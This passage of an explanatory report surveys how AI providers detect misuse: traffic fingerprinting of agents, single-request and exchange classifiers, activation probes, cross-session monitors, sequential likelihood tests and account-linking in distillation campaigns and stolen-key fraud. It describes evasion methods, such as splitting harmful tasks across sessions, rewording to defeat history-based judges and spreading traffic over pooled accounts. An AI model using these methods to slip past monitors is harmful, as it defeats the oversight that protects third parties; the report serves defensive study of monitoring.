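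Anthropic paused the plan on 15 June. *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) says that the non-interactive command and Anthropic's kit for building agents still draw on the normal limits when a user signs in with a subscription. The June notice applied the same rule to outside apps. The legal terms for Claude Code, however, forbid the companies that make such apps from routing requests through subscription accounts on behalf of their users, and require developers who build products on Claude to use API keys. The terms also say that advertised limits assume "ordinary, individual usage" and that Anthropic may enforce its rules without notice.

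Throughout the year, Anthropic decided which use to allow mainly by client software and method of payment, although its complaint was about heavy, continuous use. It can check a login or an API key more easily than it can tell whether a person is at the keyboard.

### Research on recognising agents

Researchers outside the providers have tried to recognise agents from network connections, websites and users' computers. Their results suggest that timing and structure reveal a great deal about which software is running. The researchers have not tested whether a detector can tell a harmful agent from a lawful one.

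Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, trained a classifier called AgentPrint on the size and timing of encrypted traffic between users and agents, without access to the content. It identified the right agent out of 50 known ones 86.7% of the time, and recognised which of five types of behaviour an agent was carrying out 94.1% of the time. It performed somewhat worse when the test included agents it had not seen before.

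The same research shows that a provider can learn private facts about its customers from metadata, even without reading their prompts. By combining records of which agents a person used, the researchers could also guess the person's line of work. In a study of 49 people, the correct occupational group was among the first three guesses 69.1% of the time.

Website owners see a different part of an agent's activity. Kang and colleagues built a test site and sent it traffic from six agent systems, traditional web crawlers and human visitors, all following the same instructions. A simple classifier identified every type correctly from request timing, connection details and behaviour on the page. But after only three requests, its F1 score was just over 60%. This score combines the share of real cases a classifier finds with the share of its alerts that are right. The perfect result probably overstates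 how well the method would work on the open web, because the researchers controlled the test site.

How well a classifier detects agents depends partly on the categories it is trained to use. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled a web browser. Two classifiers trained only to separate humans from bots labeled 39.1% and 34.5% of these sessions as human. When the researchers added a third category for agents, their classifiers identified all of them. The agents' sessions lacked the small mouse movements that a physical device produces, which reflected the browser-control software rather than how Claude reasoned. The difference in tasks may also have made the groups easier to separate, since the humans were solving CAPTCHAs while the agents filled in forms and read pages.

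One classifier in the experiment used a single measure and caught every agent, but only because it labelled every session an agent. Two-thirds of its alerts were wrong. A provider could mislead in the same way by advertising the share of attacks it catches without giving the number of lawful customers it flags.

These methods may not transfer to other traffic. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) states that it is still unclear whether agents on the web have observable patterns distinct from those of people and traditional bots, and that ordinary scripts can use agent tools to pose as agents. It adds that such analysis generally needs large and varied datasets, which favours companies that see a large part of web traffic. A model provider has a similar advantage on its own service, where it can compare an account with many others.

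Canale and Soulis make the most direct argument against relying on behaviour. They write that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service unrelated to AI. They tested this on one Windows computer with 12 artificial agents, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads. Two detection rules based only on program behaviour flagged every harmless twin. A detector that also checked which service each program was contacting flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most runs. The experiment was small, and they do not use it to rank detectors.

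They were looking for unapproved agents inside a company, but a provider has a similar problem. A security tester's agent can run the same tools at the same speed as an intruder's, but against a client who has agreed to the test. The difference is who owns the target and whether the owner gave permission, neither of which can be determined from the timing.

### What tempo and structure can contribute

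The value of a signal depends on how much more common it is among malicious accounts than among lawful ones. Suppose that one account in 10,000 is malicious and that 90% of malicious accounts run loops. If 10% of lawful accounts also run loops, finding one multiplies the odds of misuse by nine, to about 1 in 1,100. If 60% of lawful accounts do, it multiplies the odds by only 1.5, to about 1 in 6,700. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a loop becomes weaker evidence of misuse as more lawful customers adopt agents.

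The type of interface a person uses is no better as a guide to risk. Guru and colleagues studied banned accounts, most of which used Claude Code, and found no statistically distinguishable difference in risk among people who used only the chat interface, only the API or only agentic coding tools.

The pace of requests is more useful when a provider compares it with the account's stated use or past activity. A rate of 7,200 requests an hour is ordinary for a software company but contradicts a customer's claim that one person uses the account to practise French. A sudden change in an account's hours or client software can also justify a closer look, even if the new pattern would be normal for another account. Once investigators have found misuse by other means, the timing of requests can help them estimate its scale and how closely people supervised it.

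The structure of requests can help a provider decide which ones to read together. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic is developing signals to detect agents that carry out many steps autonomously, change direction on their own or work through external tools. Lawful coding agents also do all of these things, so the signals can identify misuse only when combined with evidence of what the steps are meant to achieve.

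## Detecting a harmful task split into harmless-looking requests

The timing and structure of requests can help a provider choose which ones to examine, but the provider has to look at their content to find out what the work is for. A system that checks one job at a time could approve every step of an attack like GTG-1002's. Since late 2024, providers and researchers have built systems that examine more of the work together, with the broadest using summaries of many sessions.

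### Classifiers on a single request

The simplest check scores the text of a single request, and the provider blocks or reviews requests that score above a chosen threshold. Anthropic describes its classifiers as Claude models prompted or fine-tuned to detect particular violations. To train one, the company writes a "constitution", a set of rules that separate forbidden from permitted content, and builds training examples from it.

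The first published version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for prompts and another for the model's outputs. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), it required 23% more computation and refused 0.38% of production traffic. Some customers, such as research chemists, could get far more false alarms than most. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder test. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes.

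Cyber misuse is harder to classify because attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things. Anthropic sorts security requests to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, into four categories. It aims to block prohibited uses, such as building ransomware. For now, it also aims to block high-risk dual-use work, such as writing exploits, although penetration testers do this every day. It aims to allow benign work, such as patching, and many low-risk dual-use requests, such as scanning public systems. A classifier can't determine from one request whether dual-use work is authorised.

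Classifiers miss some dangerous requests, so Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some that are probably harmless, a buffer it calls a safety margin. Requests blocked on Fable 5 go to a less capable model. The Hacker News (2026) reports that this happens in under 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false alarm. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that new rules and retraining had cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in testing. For hacking, Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reports a wider safety margin because of the model's greater cyber abilities, though with fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

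An outside tester sent Fable 5 harmful single-turn requests for help with planning cyberattacks, developing exploits or evading defences, and found that the model complied with none of them. That is a strong result for requests whose harmful purpose is visible in one message, but it doesn't cover a harmful task split across many messages.

### Activation probes

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token. An activation probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers as its input. In the simplest design that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the probe calculates

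*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

where *a* is the list of activations at the current token, *w* and *b* are weights learned in training, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The output is a running estimate of whether the exchange is harmful. In training, the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger an alarm.

A probe takes very little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

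One probe was tested on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. With its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, it missed about 1.4% of attacks. This nearly matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

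It is uncertain how well this would carry over to agents. The researchers cut the test exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens, and the median coding-agent request in *TraceLab* was about six times as long. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Google, 2026) found that probes trained on short texts generalise poorly to long ones. Pairing a probe with a prompted language model gave the best results with little compute, because the language model handles only the cases where the probe's score falls between two thresholds.

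### Classifiers on a whole exchange

An exchange classifier scores the prompt and the answer together and updates the score as the model generates the answer. This helps when someone scatters a harmful question through a long input, because the model has to reassemble the question to answer it. It also helps when the answer uses coded wording that can be understood only alongside the prompt.

The first exchange classifier that Cunningham and colleagues built used about 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers. They then put a check that used less compute in front of it, so that the classifier examined only suspicious traffic. In the final system, a probe monitors all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the classifier, and the system combines the probe's score with the classifier's.

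| System | Computing cost compared with the earlier pair | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

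A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The fall in cost is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the testers found only 13, 2, 5 and 1 such vulnerabilities in the four systems. The questions were also all about weapons of mass destruction. Fable 5's cyber safeguards use the same two-stage design, according to SC Media, but they have to handle far more legitimate work that resembles misuse.

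Even at a refusal rate of 0.05%, a lawful agent that sent 100 requests would have a 4.9% chance of at least one refusal, if refusals were independent. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes the same problem in classifying conversations by emotional content. When one flagged message is enough to flag a whole conversation, longer conversations are more likely to be flagged wrongly. A provider that treated any flagged request as proof of misuse would therefore suspect its heaviest users most often.

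### What a single exchange leaves out

Classifiers are much worse at detecting the pieces of a harmful task than at detecting open attempts to get round a model's safeguards. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) wrote biology and cybersecurity questions that leading models refuse, and had another model break them into smaller questions. They did the same with similar questions that leading models answer, then tested whether a classifier could tell the two groups of smaller questions apart.

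AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Llama Guard, an open-weight safety classifier from Meta, had an AUC of 0.71 on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, but only 0.60 on the harmless-looking pieces of a split task. Training it on examples of both raised its AUC to 0.89 on jailbreaks and 0.76 on the pieces, which remained harder to recognise.

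Splitting a task also weakens the models' own refusals. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) divided two harmful tasks, making a phishing kit and an incendiary device, into steps and gave them to nine models in 1,080 runs. When all the steps came in one prompt, the models supplied at least half of the necessary components 18.7% of the time. This rose to 26% when the steps came one after another in a conversation, and to 37.4% when each had its own session. At least two models showed no meaningful increase. An exchange classifier can take earlier turns in a conversation into account, but a new session doesn't include them.

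### Summaries of sessions and accounts

Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in December 2024, was an early attempt to find patterns across conversations. Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024) explains that it extracts "facets" from each conversation, such as its topic and number of turns, and groups similar conversations together. It gives each group a title and summary and arranges the groups in a hierarchy. Analysts explore the hierarchy and decide what to investigate. *Clio* (2024) reports that the system revealed coordinated misuse that was invisible in single conversations, including a network of automated accounts that Anthropic banned. It also showed where existing classifiers flagged conversations too often or too rarely.

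Clio covers many users broadly. In February 2025 Anthropic described a second method, which looks at individual users in depth. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues explain in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* that the company developed it to monitor a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site or running a click farm, which generates fake clicks to defraud advertisers, and telling them apart requires looking at many clicks.

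The method works in two stages:

1. A model reduces each prompt and answer, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, to a summary of a few hundred. The summary records the user's apparent intent and any real-world results.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report assigns a level of harm and cites particular interactions so that a reviewer can check them.

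Anthropic's staff compared the first-stage summaries with the original text and judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough. These figures measure the quality of the summaries. Sumers and colleagues don't report a detection rate or what the method costs to run. It must cost much more than a probe, because a language model has to process every interaction. The method can catch harms that nobody listed in advance. For example, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions did not mention. Its main weakness is that the second stage depends on the first-stage summaries, which may omit a detail that looks trivial in one session but matters when combined with a detail from another.

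By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both said publicly that some misuse cannot be found by checking one request at a time. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires its most capable models to have safeguards that work over a stored window of requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that, for customers whose content OpenAI does not keep, its existing checks evaluate each interaction separately. It previews a system to find patterns across related interactions. Neither company gives detection rates for these systems.

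### Adding up weak evidence

Simple arithmetic shows how much a provider can gain by considering requests together. The likelihood ratio of a request *x* is the probability of seeing it from someone misusing the model, divided by the probability of seeing it from a lawful customer:

LR(*x*) = P(*x* | misuse) / P(*x* | lawful use)

A ratio above 1 raises the odds of misuse, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. Suppose that requests are independent within each group, so that one request from a malicious or lawful account does not change the chances of the next. The provider can then multiply its starting odds by the ratio for each request. It is easier to add logarithms, which gives a running sum:

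*S*ₙ = ln LR(*x*₁) + ln LR(*x*₂) + … + ln LR(*x*ₙ)

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald turned this sum into a test that compares it with two boundaries after each observation. In this case, the tester concludes that the account is malicious if the sum is above the upper boundary, concludes that it is lawful if the sum is below the lower one, and keeps watching if the sum is between them. If α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm and β is the acceptable chance of missing real misuse, the upper boundary is approximately ln((1 − β)/α) and the lower is approximately ln(β/(1 − α)).

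Suppose that the odds of misuse start at 1 to 10,000 and that every request from an account is 1.5 times likelier under misuse. The odds then change as follows:

| Requests considered together | Combined likelihood ratio | Odds of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 to 6,667 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 1 to 2,963 |
| 10 | 57.7 | 1 to 173 |
| 23 | 11,223 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 30 | 191,751 | 19 to 1 |

It takes 23 requests to reach even odds of misuse, and after 30, misuse is much more likely than not. If an operator spreads those 30 requests over ten sessions and the provider checks each session separately, the odds of misuse for each session are about 1 to 3,000, which is too low to prompt an investigation.

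The boundaries have to reflect how rare misuse is. With α at 0.1% and β at 10%, Wald's upper boundary is ln 900, or about 6.8. The account in the example passes it after 17 requests, when the odds of misuse are only about 1 to 10. The sum must reach ln 10,000, or about 9.2, for the odds to be even.

The example also makes detection look easier than it is, because every request is evidence of misuse. Suppose instead that network scans make up 30% of requests in misuse and 20% in lawful use. A scan still has a ratio of 1.5, but every other request now has a ratio of 70/80, or 0.875, and three of those cancel out one scan. On average, a malicious account would make about 330 requests before reaching even odds. A provider therefore needs either long histories or signals that differ more between misuse and lawful use.

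### When requests depend on one another

Real requests are not independent, and in an agent loop they overlap heavily because each one repeats the history. If a suspicious file name appears once and the harness resends it in 30 requests, multiplying the likelihood ratios for each request counts the same evidence 30 times. A ratio of 1.5 becomes more than 190,000, which makes a lawful security tester look almost certainly guilty.

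The solution is to ask how likely each new request is given everything that came before it. This is the same as taking the ratio for the whole sequence:

Λₙ = P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ | misuse) / P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ | lawful use)

A repeated passage adds almost no new evidence. Related requests can also be stronger evidence together than the product of their separate likelihood ratios suggests. For example, web developers commonly ask for login pages, password-reset emails and hosting instructions. When a customer asks for all three to imitate a company they don't work for, the combination may be far more typical of a phishing operation than that product implies.

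A provider has to estimate these probabilities. For agents, *E-valuator* (2025) estimates the ratio from the scores that another system gives to each step of a run. It raises an alarm when the ratio for the whole series so far crosses a threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that if the ratio is exact, a threshold of 1/α keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below α, however long the run continues. For a 1% chance, the threshold is 100. Since the ratio is only an estimate, the method can instead set the threshold from a separate sample of normal runs, which gives a somewhat weaker guarantee.

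*E-valuator* controlled false alarms better than the alternatives on six datasets with three agents, but it was used to detect runs that failed at their task, not malicious ones. A provider has plenty of lawful runs for setting a threshold but far fewer malicious runs for estimating the ratio. The false-alarm guarantee also assumes that future lawful use will resemble the sample, but Anthropic's figures on Claude Code suggest that lawful use changes within months.

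### Experiments with monitors that follow a series of requests

Researchers have tested several monitors that collect evidence over time, but on simulated misuse rather than a provider's live traffic. Most avoid double counting by keeping a limited number of suspicious items or by counting each item once.

| Experiment | What the monitor considers | Misuse found | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
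| Isak and Dressman | Each session separately | 44.6% | About 1.8% |
| | The 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | About 4.2% |
| | An inventory of harmful components | 75.0% | About 3.6% |
| Azarafrooz, reworded scenarios | Each session separately | 14 of 26 | 12 of 28 |
| | The full history | 13 of 26 | 7 of 28 |
| | 50 selected fragments | 19 of 26 | 3 of 28 |
| Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one | Each conversation separately | 55% | 1.47% |
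| | Similar requests across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues ran an early test of the idea in 2025. They simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 prompts, kept the 30 most suspicious from each user and asked a model to judge them together. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. With a smaller model they had specially trained, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit depended heavily on the judge's ability to connect the prompts. All the monitors produced many more false alarms when harmful prompts were a smaller share of a user's history.

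Isak and Dressman's monitor, Magnet, lists the attack components found in a user's sessions instead of computing a score. Experts first write down the components that each attack requires. For each session, a model examines only the outputs and marks which components they contain. Magnet combines the marks from all of a user's sessions, counting each component once, and flags the user when the list includes a chosen fraction of the components of any attack.

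On 336 scenarios, checking sessions separately was 96.2% precise (nearly all its alerts were right), but it missed more than half of the attacks. Magnet found many more at a slightly lower precision. The false-alarm rates in the table are calculated from these figures, assuming half the scenarios were harmful. They suggest that Magnet flagged about twice as many harmless users as checking sessions separately did. The harmless cases came from ordinary ChatGPT conversations and failed attack attempts, so the test does not show how Magnet would classify professional security testers. Magnet can also find only attacks that experts have already broken down, and it assumes that each person uses one account.

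Giving a model more history does not always help. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared a judge that handled each session separately with one that received the full history and one that received 50 selected fragments. In the original scenarios, the session judge found all 26 attacks. Azarafrooz then had another model reword many of the sessions that had revealed the attacks. The full-history judge now found only 13, even though every history fitted easily within the model's input limit. In six cases it raised no alarm although the session judge had flagged at least one session, apparently because the harmless material obscured the evidence. The judge with selected fragments did best on both counts.

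The test used one family of models and so few scenarios that each one changes the detection rate by almost four percentage points. Azarafrooz works for a security company, Intrinsec AI. Many of the scenarios involve outsiders manipulating a business's agent, which is a different problem from a customer using an agent to attack others.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to a provider's own problem. The researchers' monitor gives each request a suspicion score, converts its text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and places it in a cluster with similar requests from any account. It removes exact duplicates from the cluster and adds up the highest scores. If the total passes a threshold, or the request is suspicious enough by itself, a language model examines the related requests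 together and decides whether to refuse the new one. The total resembles the running sum in Wald's test, but the researchers set the threshold from separate data instead of assuming independence.

Researchers tested a new monitor by hiding hacking exercises, divided among many agents, in a stream of ordinary coding and web conversations. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor found 81.1% to 87.2% of attacks and wrongly refused 2.35% to 3.09% of harmless conversations (its false-positive rate). A standard monitor found 75.0% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 2.72%. With a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor on a looser setting found 85.0% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 4.30%, while the standard monitor found as many only at a rate of 9.01%. The new monitor also caught attacks earlier and added almost no delay to about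 99% of requests.

These gains are useful, but false alarms are still a serious problem. In a stream of 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, a false alarm rate of 1.47% means refusing about 400 harmless ones. Misuse is probably much rarer on a real service, so a larger share of alarms would be false. However, both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and a stronger model might make fewer mistakes.

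### Signals specific to agents

Guru and colleagues say Anthropic is developing signals specific to agents. Two of these, autonomous work over many steps and changes of course without human input, would be hard to identify from one request. To recognise such a change of course, for example, a provider would have to compare the model's plan before and after a tool result and check that the user gave no new instruction in between. Another signal, a connection to external tools, is easier to find because the harness includes descriptions of the tools in its requests. Anthropic has not published error rates for any of these signals.

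Anthropic has also expanded its classifiers and probes to cover the techniques most closely associated with high-risk actors. Among the 832 banned accounts, the strongest indicator of high risk was lateral movement, or going from one compromised machine to others on the same network. The 54 actors who used Claude for it had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Several other techniques used inside a compromised network were three to five times as common among the highest-risk actors as among banned actors overall. Because everyone in the study had already broken the rules, these figures don't measure how much more often misusers ask for these techniques than lawful customers, such as penetration testers, do.

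## Linking accounts: fraudulent sign-ups, resellers and stolen keys

Monitors such as Magnet are built on the assumption that each person uses one account, but GTG-1002 used many, and other groups have since used thousands. A provider has to work out which accounts belong to such an operation before it can consider their requests together.

### Why one operation uses many accounts

An operator who opens a second account gets a second usage allowance and can carry on if the provider closes the first. Some operators also need to hide where they are. Anthropic, for example, does not sell Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

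Many of these operators buy unauthorised access from reseller networks, which sell it through pools of fraudulent or stolen accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that these networks, also called "transfer stations", open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Such networks also spread requests across cloud platforms that sell Claude, where Anthropic may see much less.

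Resellers can also put many customers behind a single account. Anthropic reported one such case in September 2026. An account opened with a random email address served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them drafted a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. A monitor that treated the account as one person would have mixed that customer's requests with everyone else's. Investigators traced the account's logins to proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used.

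### The distillation campaigns

The best-documented operations of this kind are illicit distillation campaigns. AI companies routinely distil their own models, training smaller ones on the outputs of larger ones. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when someone does it covertly, on an industrial scale and without permission.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. In a June letter to American officials, it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign (Eastland, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*).

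By September Anthropic had described campaigns by seven laboratories: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Xiaomi, SenseTime and Zhipu (called Z.ai outside China). It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba. The operators used two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first pool, of nearly 5,000 accounts, they quickly moved their traffic to the second.

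Other American companies report similar campaigns. OpenAI has accused Chinese firms of distilling its models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In February, Google disclosed attempts to extract Gemini's reasoning with more than 100,000 prompts, The Hacker News reported. By September, it had seen campaigns of more than 100 million prompts, according to Techzine.

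Even a very large campaign can look like light use when an operator spreads it over enough accounts. Dividing Anthropic's totals by the number of accounts and days gives these averages:

| Campaign | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, requests relayed from its own customers | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 13 |
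| Alibaba, as described in June | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 26 |
| Alibaba at its peak | 1 day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | Up to 860 |

If each exchange is one call to the model, 26 exchanges a day is about what a coding agent in *TraceLab* used for three tasks. Accounts active on a given day were probably busier than these averages suggest, because operators opened and lost accounts during the campaigns. Even so, a limit on each account's volume could easily have missed the first three campaigns.

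The two sets of figures for Alibaba are hard to reconcile. According to Reuters (2026), the June letter covers 22 April to 5 June, which overlaps with the period in the September report. If the September total includes all 28.8 million of the earlier exchanges, about 122 million remain for the eight weeks after 5 June. That is 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day before. The campaign may have grown more than threefold, or Anthropic may have linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after it sent the letter.

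### How investigators join the accounts

Anthropic attributed the February campaigns using network addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same actors. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, followed identical patterns and sent requests at coordinated times. Anthropic took this as a sign of load balancing, in which software spreads work across accounts so that none is overloaded.

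Repeated prompts can connect accounts that have no card or address in common. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and provide complete, transparent reasoning. Any business might send this once, but in a distillation campaign, variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Anthropic found an even more regular pattern in Alibaba's traffic, where the operators' software added the same instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning.

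This signal is weaker when a laboratory collects exchanges from real users. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed those customers Claude's answers and saved exchanges for training. The customers were doing unrelated work, so their prompts would have varied much more than a script's. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which had got them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations. A provider could identify every account behind those conversations without finding one that belonged to SenseTime.

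Linking accounts is easier than naming the organisation behind them. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a shared card or address may identify only the reseller. To identify the customer, investigators need evidence from the customer's side. In February Anthropic used request metadata to trace DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the company's public product plans. Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Many lawful customers also switch quickly to new models, so this would be weak evidence without the metadata.

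Lawful customers also share many of these signals. Employees of one company may use the same payment card and office network, scheduled programs often start on the hour, and everyone who uses a popular harness sends the same instructions. Coincidences are a serious problem because there are so many pairs of accounts. Among *n* accounts there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a provider with 10 million accounts has about 50 trillion. If two unrelated accounts have a one-in-a-million chance of matching on some signal, the provider will find about 50 million false matches. If it requires a second match that is just as rare and independent of the first, it will find about 50.

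Real signals are rarely independent, since colleagues who share a card usually share a network too. False links can also spread. If account A shares a card with B, and B shares an address with C, a system that joins every linked pair will put A and C in the same group although they have nothing in common. If the address B and C share belongs to a large university's network, much of the university could end up in the group.

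### How strong the attribution is

The accused companies have said little publicly. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to Reuters in February, as Babu reported in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*. Alibaba had no comment for Bloomberg in June and did not immediately respond to the September accusations, according to CNA (2026).

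China's Ministry of Commerce gave a fuller answer after American officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, released in July. According to the translation in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry said that the accusations lacked evidence and were a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that the accusers ignored how soon Chinese models appear after American ones. MiniMax switched targets within a day, which suggests that a lab can start collecting a new model's outputs almost immediately, although it still needs time to train on them.

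Anthropic has described its evidence but hasn't published the underlying metadata or account records, so outsiders can't check the links. The US government supports much of what Anthropic says. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names five of the seven laboratories Anthropic named and adds StepFun. It covers models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Claude.

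But the agencies' advisory contains at least one chronological error. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. The mistake is a reason to be cautious about the advisory's details, though it does not refute the wider accusation. The agencies may also have relied partly on information from the companies, in which case their support for the accusation is not fully independent.

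### Tools for pooling accounts

Hackers use the same kind of infrastructure as the laboratories. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a group linked to China that tried to use a public script for opening premium AI accounts and immediately cancelling them. The script's makers said it could also complete the checks meant to confirm that a new user is a real person. A second China-linked group, which has targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia, used software that pools accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

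Google Threat Intelligence Group recommends that providers analyse data on the networks used by such aggregators, and reports that this data helped it disrupt misuse. Aggregators are also convenient for lawful work, because they let a developer reach several models through one connection, so using one is not in itself evidence of harm. A provider that blocked every address linked to an aggregator would cut off lawful developers along with the hackers.

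*Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of the tools themselves. It covers 513 open-source projects that turn the free access companies offer through websites and apps into an unauthorised API. The projects, 93% of which dated from 2026, drew on 64 services. The most popular project had 75,841 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could examine, 58 explicitly prohibited at least one of the practices involved.

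Hou and colleagues traced 1,588 routes by which the projects reached a model. On 304 of them (19.1%), the software could choose among several accounts or rotate through them. They point out that each request can then pass the provider's checks even though the combined use exceeds what one person is allowed. Half the routes also reconstructed prompts or conversation histories, so the text that reaches the provider may differ from what the user's own software sent. The researchers examined code rather than traffic, so the study does not show how many people use these tools or what they use them for. They excluded projects that relied only on paid subscriptions or developer APIs, which resellers also exploit.

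### When the account belongs to a lawful customer

A thief who uses a stolen API key sends requests through a real customer's account, which has a valid payment method and perhaps years of ordinary use. Looking for shared cards or false identities won't reveal the theft, so the provider has to check whether the account's usage has changed.

The market for stolen access is growing. According to SecurityBrief, Google found that average prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled in 2026 and that some malware now searches coding assistants' settings files, which may contain keys in plain text. A criminal group that Google tracks as UNC6780 collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026). Techzine reports that resellers in one large campaign offered hijacked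 access at 40 to 60 percent below retail.

The customer pays for the thief's use, at least until someone notices. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a software architect who received a bill for $25,000 of use he never authorised, and an organisation whose bill reached nearly $1 million before anyone discovered and contained the fraud. In a case Anthropic disclosed, extortionists used a stolen key for about three weeks, including to attack other organisations.

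Total request volume is a poor way to detect a careful thief. Suppose a company averages 10,000 requests a day, with a standard deviation of 1,500. A thief who adds 1,000 a day raises the total by two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is well within normal variation. If the provider counts requests by network address, the thief's 1,000 may be easy to see, because they all come from networks the company has not used before. AWS's GuardDuty makes this kind of comparison.

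The subject of the requests can change too. Hou and colleagues cite a project that let programmers use the customer-support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle as a coding assistant. This didn't require a stolen key, but it would affect the traffic in a similar way, since requests about software would come from an account normally used to answer questions about food.

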